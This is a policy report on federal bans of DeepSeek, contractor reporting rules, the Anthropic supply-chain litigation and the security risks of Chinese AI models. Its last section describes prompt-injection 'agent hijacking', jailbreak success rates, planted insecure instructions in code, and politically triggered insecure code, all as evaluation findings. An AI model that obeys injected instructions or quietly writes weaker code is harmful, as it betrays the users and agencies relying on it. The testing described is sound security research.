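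| Payroll program whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code | Probably not | Unclear |
| American tool fine-tuned from Moonshot's Kimi | No | No |

The Register found it unclear whether "developed using" covers only products that connect to a DeepSeek model or every program written with its help. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* describes the ban broadly, as covering any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models. On that reading, an agency might have to replace its payroll system because one of the vendor's programmers once asked DeepSeek for help with a sorting function. The agency could not tell this from the finished program, and the vendor might not know either.

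A more workable reading would cover products that contain a DeepSeek model, send requests to one, or were trained on its outputs. This would still cover the Ohio company's tool. CISA could probably settle the question with a page of guidance. Gabrielle Hempel, a strategist at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro the challenge will be making such requirements clear and technically enforceable.

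Even the narrow reading requires agencies to know which AI models their software uses. Services such as OpenRouter pass a customer's requests to many models, and The Register pointed out that an agency could use DeepSeek through such a service without realising.

### What contractors have to do

The order applies to agencies, and a clause in their contracts extends it to suppliers. The clause is 52.204-30 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, and dates from an interim rule in the Federal Register (2023). Some newer contracts contain an equivalent clause, 52.240-91.

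A contractor with this clause must:

- check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months
- make a "reasonable inquiry" if a new order could affect its supply chain
- report any covered product within three business days of identifying it
- send more information about how it is dealing with the problem within ten business days of the first report
- put most of the clause into its subcontracts, so that subcontractors also have to look

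Suppose a contractor runs a claims system for the Department of Health and Human Services, and on Wednesday, October 28, a subcontractor admits that its document search tool uses a model fine-tuned from DeepSeek. The contractor must report this by Monday, November 2. The deadline depends on when the contractor identifies the product, so if the subcontractor had said nothing until March, the report wouldn't have been due until March.

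A reasonable inquiry covers only information the company already has, and the clause doesn't require an audit. A contractor could therefore ask its subcontractors, receive honest but uninformed answers, and report nothing. The inquiry works well enough for hardware labeled with its manufacturer's name, but a renamed model inside another company's software is much harder to find this way.

The reporting duty can begin before the contract forbids the product. When the Acronis order came out, the prohibition applied to new contracts and to existing ones after a modification, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). A company with an older contract might have to disclose a DeepSeek product before learning what the agency wants done about it.

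The restriction covers products that a contractor uses to do government work, as well as those it delivers. It would apply to a consultant who used DeepSeek to draft a report for the Treasury, even if the Treasury received only the finished report. The consultant could apparently still use DeepSeek for a private client, as long as that work was unrelated to the contract.

### Restrictions before and beside the order

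Agencies had started blocking DeepSeek long before Mullin's order. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking it on January 28, 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Department of Agriculture did the same that day and the Transportation Department followed on January 30, according to FedScoop. NASA, the Navy and the Commerce Department also banned it. The Treasury thought it didn't need a ban because its existing purchasing controls would have kept DeepSeek out.

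Agencies decided separately to block DeepSeek, and some of the blocks were almost accidental. The Department of Agriculture blocked public AI sites that Microsoft's security software rated as risky, including DeepSeek. The office of the federal chief information officer informally tried to find out which agencies were using DeepSeek, but a former White House official told FedScoop that nothing significant came of it.

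Network blocks work fairly well against hosted use. An agency can block DeepSeek's web addresses, though the Department of Transportation initially had trouble finding them all. These blocks don't stop DeepSeek's weights from running inside an American vendor's product. The removal order covers that use, at least on paper, and replaces a patchwork of measures with one rule for the civilian agencies.

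A complete ban would hinder agencies that need to study these models. The Energy Department kept DeepSeek from general use but let two of its national laboratories examine it, according to FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs study DeepSeek*. Under the order, a civilian laboratory that wanted to keep a copy on its systems would apparently need an exception from CISA.

Congress began with the military and intelligence agencies. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 bans DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it, at the Pentagon, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026). Tamindir, citing TechCrunch, reports that a December 2025 law also restricted DeepSeek on intelligence and national security systems. One example of such a restriction, in legislative text from a database run by the Emerging Technology Observatory,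 requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing DeepSeek, including from systems that contractors operate for the intelligence agencies.

FASCSA gives the homeland security secretary power only over civilian systems. This explains the Pentagon's omission from Homeland Security's order more simply than the earlier ban, which Freedom Bunker suggests was the main reason.

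The Pentagon can also restrict other Chinese developers through its list of Chinese military companies, called the 1260H list after the section of law that created it. On June 8, 2026, the department added Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Baidu, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Listing limits the Pentagon's purchases from these companies and its contracts with firms whose lobbyists also work for them. But a purchasing limit works poorly for open-weight models, because an American contractor may build one into a product without buying anything from Alibaba.

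The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has added contract provisions that require contractors and subcontractors to protect government data processed by large language models, according to ExecutiveGov. This requirement applies wherever a model comes from. GSA's March 2026 draft would also have limited contractors to American AI systems. If the provisions now in use keep that limit, they exclude far more models than the DeepSeek order does.

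### Proposals to ban AI by country of origin

Excluding companies one at a time is slow. The civilian order against DeepSeek came about 18 months after agencies began blocking its service, and it did not cover any other Chinese developer. Some lawmakers would rather exclude AI by country of origin.

The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would require the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC) to publish a list of AI from foreign adversaries (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) and update it at least every 180 days. Agencies would generally have to stop buying and using listed AI, with exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical functions. A company could get its product removed from the list by showing that a foreign adversary hadn't developed it.

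Regular updates would be an improvement, because Chinese companies release new models every few weeks, but 180 days between updates is still a long time. A model released just after one update could be obsolete before the next, so the list would never cover it unless it named developers as well as products.

The bill and the DeepSeek order also differ in scope. The order covers one company and, through the removal duty, anything others build with its models. The bill would cover many developers but might not cover the Ohio company's tool, because an American company developed the final product. An agency could therefore have to remove a tool based on DeepSeek but keep a nearly identical one based on Qwen.

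Delisting would also give companies a test they could try to pass, which the DeepSeek order does not. The test would be of little use to DeepSeek, which can't change its Chinese origin, but it could be more useful to a Singaporean or American company with Chinese investors. Under the order, a supplier can only hope for a favorable annual review or a court's intervention.

The China FIREWALL Act is another proposed ban based on origin. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends unless it passes them. The House report of November 2026 also backed banning suppliers by origin, so the idea will probably return in the next Congress.

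### The same powers against an American company

FASCSA doesn't require a supplier to be foreign. In 2026 the Pentagon used it against Anthropic, an American company, in a dispute over what the military could do with Claude.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Hegseth formalized that designation on March 3. A March 6 memo gave military leaders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

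The process used against Anthropic differed from the one used against DeepSeek. Hegseth relied on a section of FASCSA that needs no recommendation from the FASC and on an older military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its own contracts. The government had not issued a FASCSA exclusion order against Anthropic when the law firm Wiley reviewed the case in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). The designation also took effect immediately, whereas the FASC process gives a supplier 30 days to respond first.

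In March, Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) argued that penalising an American developer would create an opening for cheaper Chinese ones. The headline was only partly right at the time, because the Pentagon had already blocked DeepSeek and Congress had banned its use there. The three FASCSA orders have since made the comparison out of date.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in two courts because FASCSA cases have to go to the D.C. Circuit. It won one case and lost the other.

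In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims under the military procurement law. Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation against the company for speaking out, and wrote in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the record behind the government's actions "is slim." *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. This is a reasonable concern for any military customer, but the government could also address it by declining to renew the contract.

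On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The case depended largely on the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the risk that somebody may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the whole list implied bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" can mean to control something skilfully, so the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

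The court found the Pentagon's fear reasonable on fairly modest evidence. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. But the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

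Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as a defence against people who subvert products through deception. She warned that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk if it is willing to enforce contract terms that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar argument. CCIA is a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, but the argument has merit because many software licences restrict what a customer may do, and every company that updates its product can change how the product works.

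The two rulings are partly compatible because the statutes are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the military procurement law might require a bad motive. But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that the designation resulted from failed contract negotiations and had no causal connection to the company's speech.

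For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can stop contractors from using it on military work. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think contractors with the FASCSA clauses may have to identify and report their use of Anthropic's products on Pentagon contracts, much as civilian contractors do for DeepSeek.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the whole court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings that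 favored the executive branch since 2018.

The outcome also matters to Chinese suppliers, because the FASC's orders depend on the same definition. Under the majority's reading, the government wouldn't have to show that DeepSeek meant harm. Henderson's reading would give DeepSeek an argument, but probably not a winning one, because Homeland Security's main worry is that data will reach the Chinese government, and the definition expressly covers extracting data.

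## Data sent to a foreign developer

Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek depends mainly on an argument about data, which has four steps:

1. Officials or contractors type sensitive material into DeepSeek's hosted service.
2. DeepSeek stores the material in China, or can reach it from there.
3. Chinese law lets the government make DeepSeek hand it over.
4. Combined with other data, the material gives China useful intelligence.

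The argument needs all four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### What officials type

There is little evidence that federal staff have typed anything important into DeepSeek. Published accounts of its use at the Pentagon don't describe what anyone typed, and in June 2025 FedScoop found that federal workers mostly weren't trying to reach DeepSeek from government systems. FedScoop's finding doesn't cover personal phones, which an agency's network block doesn't affect.

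The best evidence that officials will give sensitive government data to chatbots involves ChatGPT. In the summer of 2025, CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, reportedly uploaded contracting documents to its public version. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that the documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and that the uploads set off security alerts and a Homeland Security review. CISA said that Gottumukkala had permission for short-term, limited use, as Senator Chuck Grassley noted in a letter asking about the case. If the head of the agency that defends civilian networks did this, other officials will presumably do the same with whichever chatbot they prefer.

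### Where the data goes

In its February 2026 privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) tells users that it will "directly collect, process and store" their personal data in China, including what they type, their account details, IP addresses and device identifiers. DeepSeek keeps prompts for as long as the user has an account, and its corporate group may use them to train models. It may also share data with public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary. Such clauses are fairly common in the industry.

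(Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, describes the policy of December 2024 as silent on where DeepSeek stored data. But Italy's privacy regulator concluded from the policy in force in January 2025 that the data was in China, and an older DeepSeek policy also mentions servers there.)

NowSecure (2025), a company that sells security testing for mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real phones and found several problems:

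- The app sent some device and registration details without encryption. DeepSeek had switched off the iPhone protection that normally prevents this.
- One part of the app used an outdated encryption method, with the key written into the app itself.
- The app stored usernames, passwords and encryption keys where someone with the unlocked phone might recover them.
- The app sent data to Volcengine, a cloud platform developed by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance.

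Most of these flaws have little to do with China. Unencrypted traffic exposes a user to anyone who can watch the network. The app's chat addresses used encryption, so an eavesdropper on a hotel's Wi-Fi could learn about an official's phone but probably couldn't read the prompts. NowSecure couldn't tell whether DeepSeek was only using Volcengine's cloud service or sharing data more widely with ByteDance, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

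Other researchers found that DeepSeek's web login page contained disguised code linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company barred from operating in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that the code could send some login information to the company.

In April 2025 the House's China committee went further, reporting as its first finding that DeepSeek channels Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. Later in the report, it conceded that nobody had confirmed how much data went that way. It also pointed to tracking tools from ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent. DeepSeek admits that data reaches China, but the committee's evidence for the China Mobile route was weaker. The route may not matter much, since the Chinese authorities could ask DeepSeek for the data.

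In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public, with more than a million lines of chat histories and secret keys, according to Christakis. Any country's intelligence service could have read this data without asking the company for it.

### What regulators found, and what DeepSeek changed

South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States between January 15 and February 15, 2025. DeepSeek had neither asked for consent nor disclosed the transfers, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek sent the contents of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, the ByteDance affiliate that runs Volcengine.

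DeepSeek replied that the affiliate was legally separate from ByteDance and that the transfers helped to improve security and the app's interface. The regulator answered that these improvements didn't require entire prompts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The Korean findings are stronger evidence than NowSecure's because they show that prompts, as well as device data, reached a second Chinese company, though not that any reached the Chinese government.

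The regulator estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users. That figure appears to be 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which would count someone who used the app every day as 30 users.

Italy acted faster and on less evidence. Its regulator, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on January 28, 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that EU data protection law didn't apply to it and that it had no plans to enter the Italian market. On January 30 the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), bases its finding that storage in China breached EU security requirements on DeepSeek's own privacy policy, not on an inspection.

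The Italian ban was still in place a year later but has been hard to enforce. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the regulator can't make internet providers block the site, though Italian authorities can do this for illegal betting sites. Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores, and both declined.

Christakis doubts some European regulators' claim that DeepSeek illegally transferred data to China, because the EU's transfer rules don't cover a foreign company that collects data directly from users. DeepSeek still has to meet the EU's other data protection requirements. Direct collection is worse for security, because there is no European or American company in between that could notice or resist a demand from the Chinese government.

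DeepSeek made several changes in 2025:

- On February 14 it removed typing patterns from the list of data it collects, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged*. (The House committee still listed them two months later.)
- On April 10 it stopped sending South Korean users' prompts to Volcano Engine.
- On April 28 it resumed downloads in South Korea, with a Korean-language privacy policy, after accepting some of the regulator's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. It also let users there opt out of having their data used for training.
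- In late May it appointed a representative in the EU, as the law requires.

South Korea's investigation of DeepSeek ended in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*. But DeepSeek still stores data in China, and the security argument depends on that. The current state of its iPhone app is less clear. Homeland Security's July 2026 order cited public research on the app's flaws but didn't mention any new test, and NowSecure's findings were 17 months old by then.

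### What Chinese law requires

American officials usually cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Its most relevant articles are:

- **Article 7:** every organisation and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and keep what they know about it secret.
- **Article 14:** intelligence agencies may call on organisations and citizens for necessary help.
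- **Article 16:** officers with the proper documents may enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take files.
- **Article 17:** officers may use or requisition communications equipment and buildings.
- **Article 28:** anyone who obstructs intelligence work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

The law also requires agencies to respect human rights and legitimate interests (Article 8) and to stay within their powers (Article 19), and it allows anyone to report abuses (Article 27). But no article gives a company the right to refuse a request.

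English versions of Article 14 differ. In a machine translation of the official text, agencies "require" help, while the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* uses the milder "request". The difference matters little if refusing a request counts as obstruction, but the law doesn't specify whether it does.

Repealing the 2017 law wouldn't remove the risk, because officers could already enter premises, inspect records and requisition equipment under the Counterespionage Law and the Cybersecurity Law, as Lawfare pointed out. The Data Security Law of 2021 is more direct, since it requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies obtain data for national security purposes. Other Chinese developers have to obey it too. In its *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), Moonshot AI promises users that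 it complies strictly with this law.

Scholars have argued over how far these laws compel companies, mostly in connection with the telecommunications company Huawei. Huawei commissioned an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to the US Federal Communications Commission, according to the Financial Times. The American legal scholar Donald Clarke published a long rebuttal, *The Zhong Lun Declaration on the Obligations of Huawei* (Clarke, 2019). Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei.

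Critics also questioned the opinion's independence. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* pointed out that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Communist Party secretary. Huawei also cited a review by the international law firm Clifford Chance, but the review carried a disclaimer that it wasn't an opinion on Chinese law.

The dispute is partly over whether "in accordance with the law" limits Article 7 to duties that another statute spells out or only requires agencies to follow their own procedures. The harder question is whether any limit would hold in practice. A company that thought a request unlawful would have to resist the security services in a country where the Communist Party controls the courts, and it probably couldn't tell its customers about the request.

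Beijing's main reply is that the duty has geographical limits. In 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted that organisations must assist intelligence work but said China asks companies to "strictly abide by local laws" abroad. This might reassure Huawei's customers, whose equipment is outside China. But even this narrow reading of the intelligence law would protect DeepSeek's users much less, because their data is in China, where the local law is Chinese law.

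There is no public proof that Chinese intelligence has obtained anyone's DeepSeek prompts. An unnamed American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping Chinese military and intelligence operations, FedScoop reported, but the government hasn't published evidence. Because Article 7 requires secrecy, the lack of proof is only weak evidence that no prompts have been obtained. China has also added a category of "work secrets" for information that isn't a state secret but could do harm if it leaked, according to NKK's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a Swedish research brief.

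China's foreign ministry responded to the DeepSeek order by objecting to the "over-generalization of national security", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

### From data to intelligence

According to CyberScoop, Homeland Security argues that the data, alone or with public information, "could produce actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes. This is plausible even if nobody types a secret. Suppose ten employees of one agency ask DeepSeek about the same Zambian copper mine in the same week. Each question is harmless alone, but someone who saw all ten could guess that the agency is planning something there.

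NowSecure gives an example in which two users ask the app which elements are commonly used in nanoparticles. One appears to be a student writing a paper. The other is using a new iPad connected to FirstNet, the network for American emergency services, and might be worth spying on. NowSecure admits that the example is contrived, but the app does collect details that could distinguish the two users, such as the device's name, which on an iPhone often includes the owner's name.

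However, a foreign government doesn't need DeepSeek for most of this. Millions of apps collect similar device data, and anyone can buy it from data brokers. DeepSeek also collects prompts, which can show what an official is working on or worried about. How much intelligence the prompts contain depends on what officials type, which is the first step and the one with the least evidence.

### Self-hosted models and American services

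The argument works very differently depending on who receives the prompt:

| How an official uses AI | Who receives the prompt | Governments that could most easily compel disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | DeepSeek | China |
| American app that forwards prompts to DeepSeek | The app's developer and DeepSeek | United States and China |
| DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud | The cloud provider | United States |
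| DeepSeek's weights on the agency's own servers | Nobody outside the agency | None |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | United States |

The second step of the argument fails when an organisation hosts the model itself, because its prompts don't go to China, as VentureBeat explained when the model became popular. DeepSeek then has no prompts to hand over, however broad its legal duties are. Even NowSecure, which urged organisations to ban the app, suggested self-hosting the model or using Microsoft's hosted version.

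A model's weights can't send data by themselves. The software that runs them could, but an agency can put the model on a machine with no outside connection. Data exposure is therefore a good reason to ban DeepSeek's app, but removing a properly isolated copy of the company's model would require a different reason, such as a backdoor.

An American app that forwards prompts to DeepSeek is harder to spot. DeepSeek's privacy policy doesn't cover people who use other developers' apps, and leaves those developers to explain what happens to the data. Network addresses may not reveal where the data goes either. NowSecure traced one of the Volcengine addresses to a server in the United States that appeared to belong to an American telecommunications company. An agency that blocked only traffic to Chinese addresses would have missed traffic to that server.

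China can't use its own law to demand prompts from an American provider unless the provider keeps data or staff in China. The US government's counterintelligence centre warns that China's laws give it grounds to access data that American firms hold in China, and may compel their Chinese employees to help with intelligence work (NCSC, 2023). China can also try to steal data from servers in the United States. In late 2024, a China-based group known as Salt Typhoon broke into American internet providers.

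The US government can also compel American companies to disclose data, including data they store abroad. This is a much smaller worry for a US federal agency, but a German ministry could make nearly the same argument against ChatGPT that Homeland Security makes against DeepSeek.

Gottumukkala's documents ended up outside the government's control even though OpenAI is American. They could leak through a breach or a mistake at the company, and banning DeepSeek would not have reduced that risk. A rule about what staff may upload to any outside chatbot would have covered both his uploads and the Pentagon's DeepSeek users.

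## Risks inside the model itself

Self-hosting a Chinese model doesn't change what its developer trained into the weights. The model may still follow an attacker's instructions, write insecure code, give censored or slanted answers, or contain a planted backdoor.

The cause of each problem determines which other models share it. If the cause is Chinese law or state influence, a comparable American model shouldn't have the problem. If the cause is too little safety training, a Chinese developer could avoid the problem by doing more, and an American model with equally little training could have it too. If the problem comes with open weights, it will also affect American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

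### Obeying an attacker

Suppose an agency uses an AI agent to sort its incoming email, and someone sends a message containing an instruction to forward the staff's passwords. The agent may treat this text as a command and carry it out, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. A jailbreak is different because the attack comes from the user, who usually words a harmful request in a way that gets past the model's refusals.

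In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4). R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. R1-0528 also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

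Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." But the results covered only one Chinese developer, and CAISI's later work suggests that foreign origin is a poor explanation for hijacking.

Most of that later work didn't test hijacking. A CAISI (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is about how well the model can hack.

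The exception is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026). CAISI hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and scenario. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that continually generated new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American ones.

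GLM-5.2 shows that a Chinese open-weight model can resist hijacking fairly well. Just Security proposed a single testing standard for all models, covering hijacking among other risks, and predicted that no Chinese model "would come close" to passing. That prediction looks too pessimistic about GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

The comparison with closed models also reflected safeguards added outside of training. CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, with no extra protection. The American models had the additional safeguards their developers provide to the public, such as separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. This is a fair comparison of what an agency would get by default, but an agency that hosts a model itself can add its own filters and might close part of the gap.

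American models can be hijacked too. CAISI found that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the attacks used in earlier tests, but that attacks designed for the new version succeeded far more often. GLM-5.2's perfect score against public attacks therefore does not show that it would resist attacks designed for it.

Coding assistants have a similar weakness. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested ten open-weight models by planting insecure instructions in the code the models read. Between 77% and 92% of the resulting programs had weaknesses of at least medium severity, compared with 2% to 5% without the planted instructions. The study included no heavily safety-trained or closed models, so it can't show whether open weights are the cause.

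Weaker safety training is probably the best explanation for DeepSeek's results. Open weights are a less likely one, because OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was among the American models CAISI tested, has them too. Some evidence also suggests that Chinese developers pay less attention to safety, or at least publish less about it. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the models had results published at or before launch. However, the companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

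Chinese testers have found weaknesses as well. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, rated nine of 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models medium risk on its own scale, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Chinese models also tend to have weak safeguards against misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. Its successor, GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive tasks the security company Irregular gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

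Open weights are a large part of the misuse problem because anyone who self-hosts an open-weight model, American or foreign, can strip out its refusals. The danger comes mainly from attackers outside the government. Removing GLM from an agency's servers wouldn't protect the agency from them, because they can run their own copies.

### Insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examines whether DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code when a prompt mentions subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike, an American security company, suspected that it did. The company ran the model directly from its weights so that filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results.

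The researchers tested R1 on 50 coding tasks, such as building a login system, and varied only a line in the instructions that said whom the code was for. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of this line, collecting 30,250 responses. Another AI model scored the security of each program from 1 to 5. To check the scoring, a person separately marked 85 of the programs, and the scoring model was right about which code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

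R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instructions contained no trigger words, and in 27.2% when CrowdStrike told it that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, also led to significantly less secure code.

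In a follow-up test, R1 built a working website for Uyghurs but left its admin panel open to anyone. When the researchers asked for a football fan club's website, the flaws were much milder.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things. That association could then have made its code less secure, a kind of side effect researchers call emergent misalignment. If this explanation is right, Chinese political control caused the insecure code unintentionally.

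The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the line produced 250 responses, so 27.2% would be 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 for a baseline of the same size. A gap this large would appear by chance roughly 3% of the time in a single comparison, but CrowdStrike could make 120 such comparisons and presumably chose one of the most striking results as its example. The broader pattern for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong is better evidence because it is based on many more responses.

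The wording of a prompt can also affect the security of generated code for reasons unrelated to politics. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical part at a time from coding prompts and found that phrasing influenced the security of code from open models. CrowdStrike compared R1 with two Western open models, but its published account gives the Western models' rates of vulnerable code only for prompts without trigger words, so it is hard to tell how much the security of their code would also have varied with wording.

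An attempt to replicate the result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes giving R1 20 tasks, five times each, under each of three conditions: two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a neutral control. The triggers made no noticeable difference there or in a separate set of 282 coding problems. But the researchers had no security background and lacked some details of CrowdStrike's method. A test with 100 responses per trigger would miss an 8-point difference more than half the time. In one version of the test, about 85% of R1's code was vulnerable even without triggers, which left little room to get worse. The failed replication is a reason for caution about CrowdStrike's finding but doesn't refute that finding.

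In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, ran a broader test comparing four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6 (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026). The table shows how the security of each model's code changed when the prompt said that an administration tool was for a US government agency, and how often each model refused mock government tasks that Beijing would dislike.

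| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

The Chinese models differ from each other more than most of them differ from Claude. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). DeepSeek, the only Chinese developer named in the federal exclusion orders, showed a change of just 5%, which could easily be noise.

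The table also doesn't fit very well with the idea that political training makes code insecure. If that idea were right, the models that refuse the most political tasks would probably also write the worst code for the US government. But MiniMax refused more tasks than Qwen and its code worsened much less, while Kimi refused about a third of the tasks with no change in its code.

Booz Allen calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment and says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. According to its technical appendix, it scored only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, largely because of refusals.

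It's also unclear how far the results apply to self-hosted models. The main report lists both cloud services and locally hosted copies among the ways Booz Allen accessed the models, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. The researcher Lennart Heim told Fox News that Chinese models accessed online may be more prone to bias.

Heim found the study credible but thought the difference in security was "probably not that large in practice". Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said that Booz Allen's prompts were unnatural, because a real official would be unlikely to tell the model who they work for, and that the evidence didn't support claims about Chinese models as a class. Heim's partial answer to the point about prompts is that a coding agent reads the files it works on, and a licence notice at the top of a file may name the agency that owns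 it.

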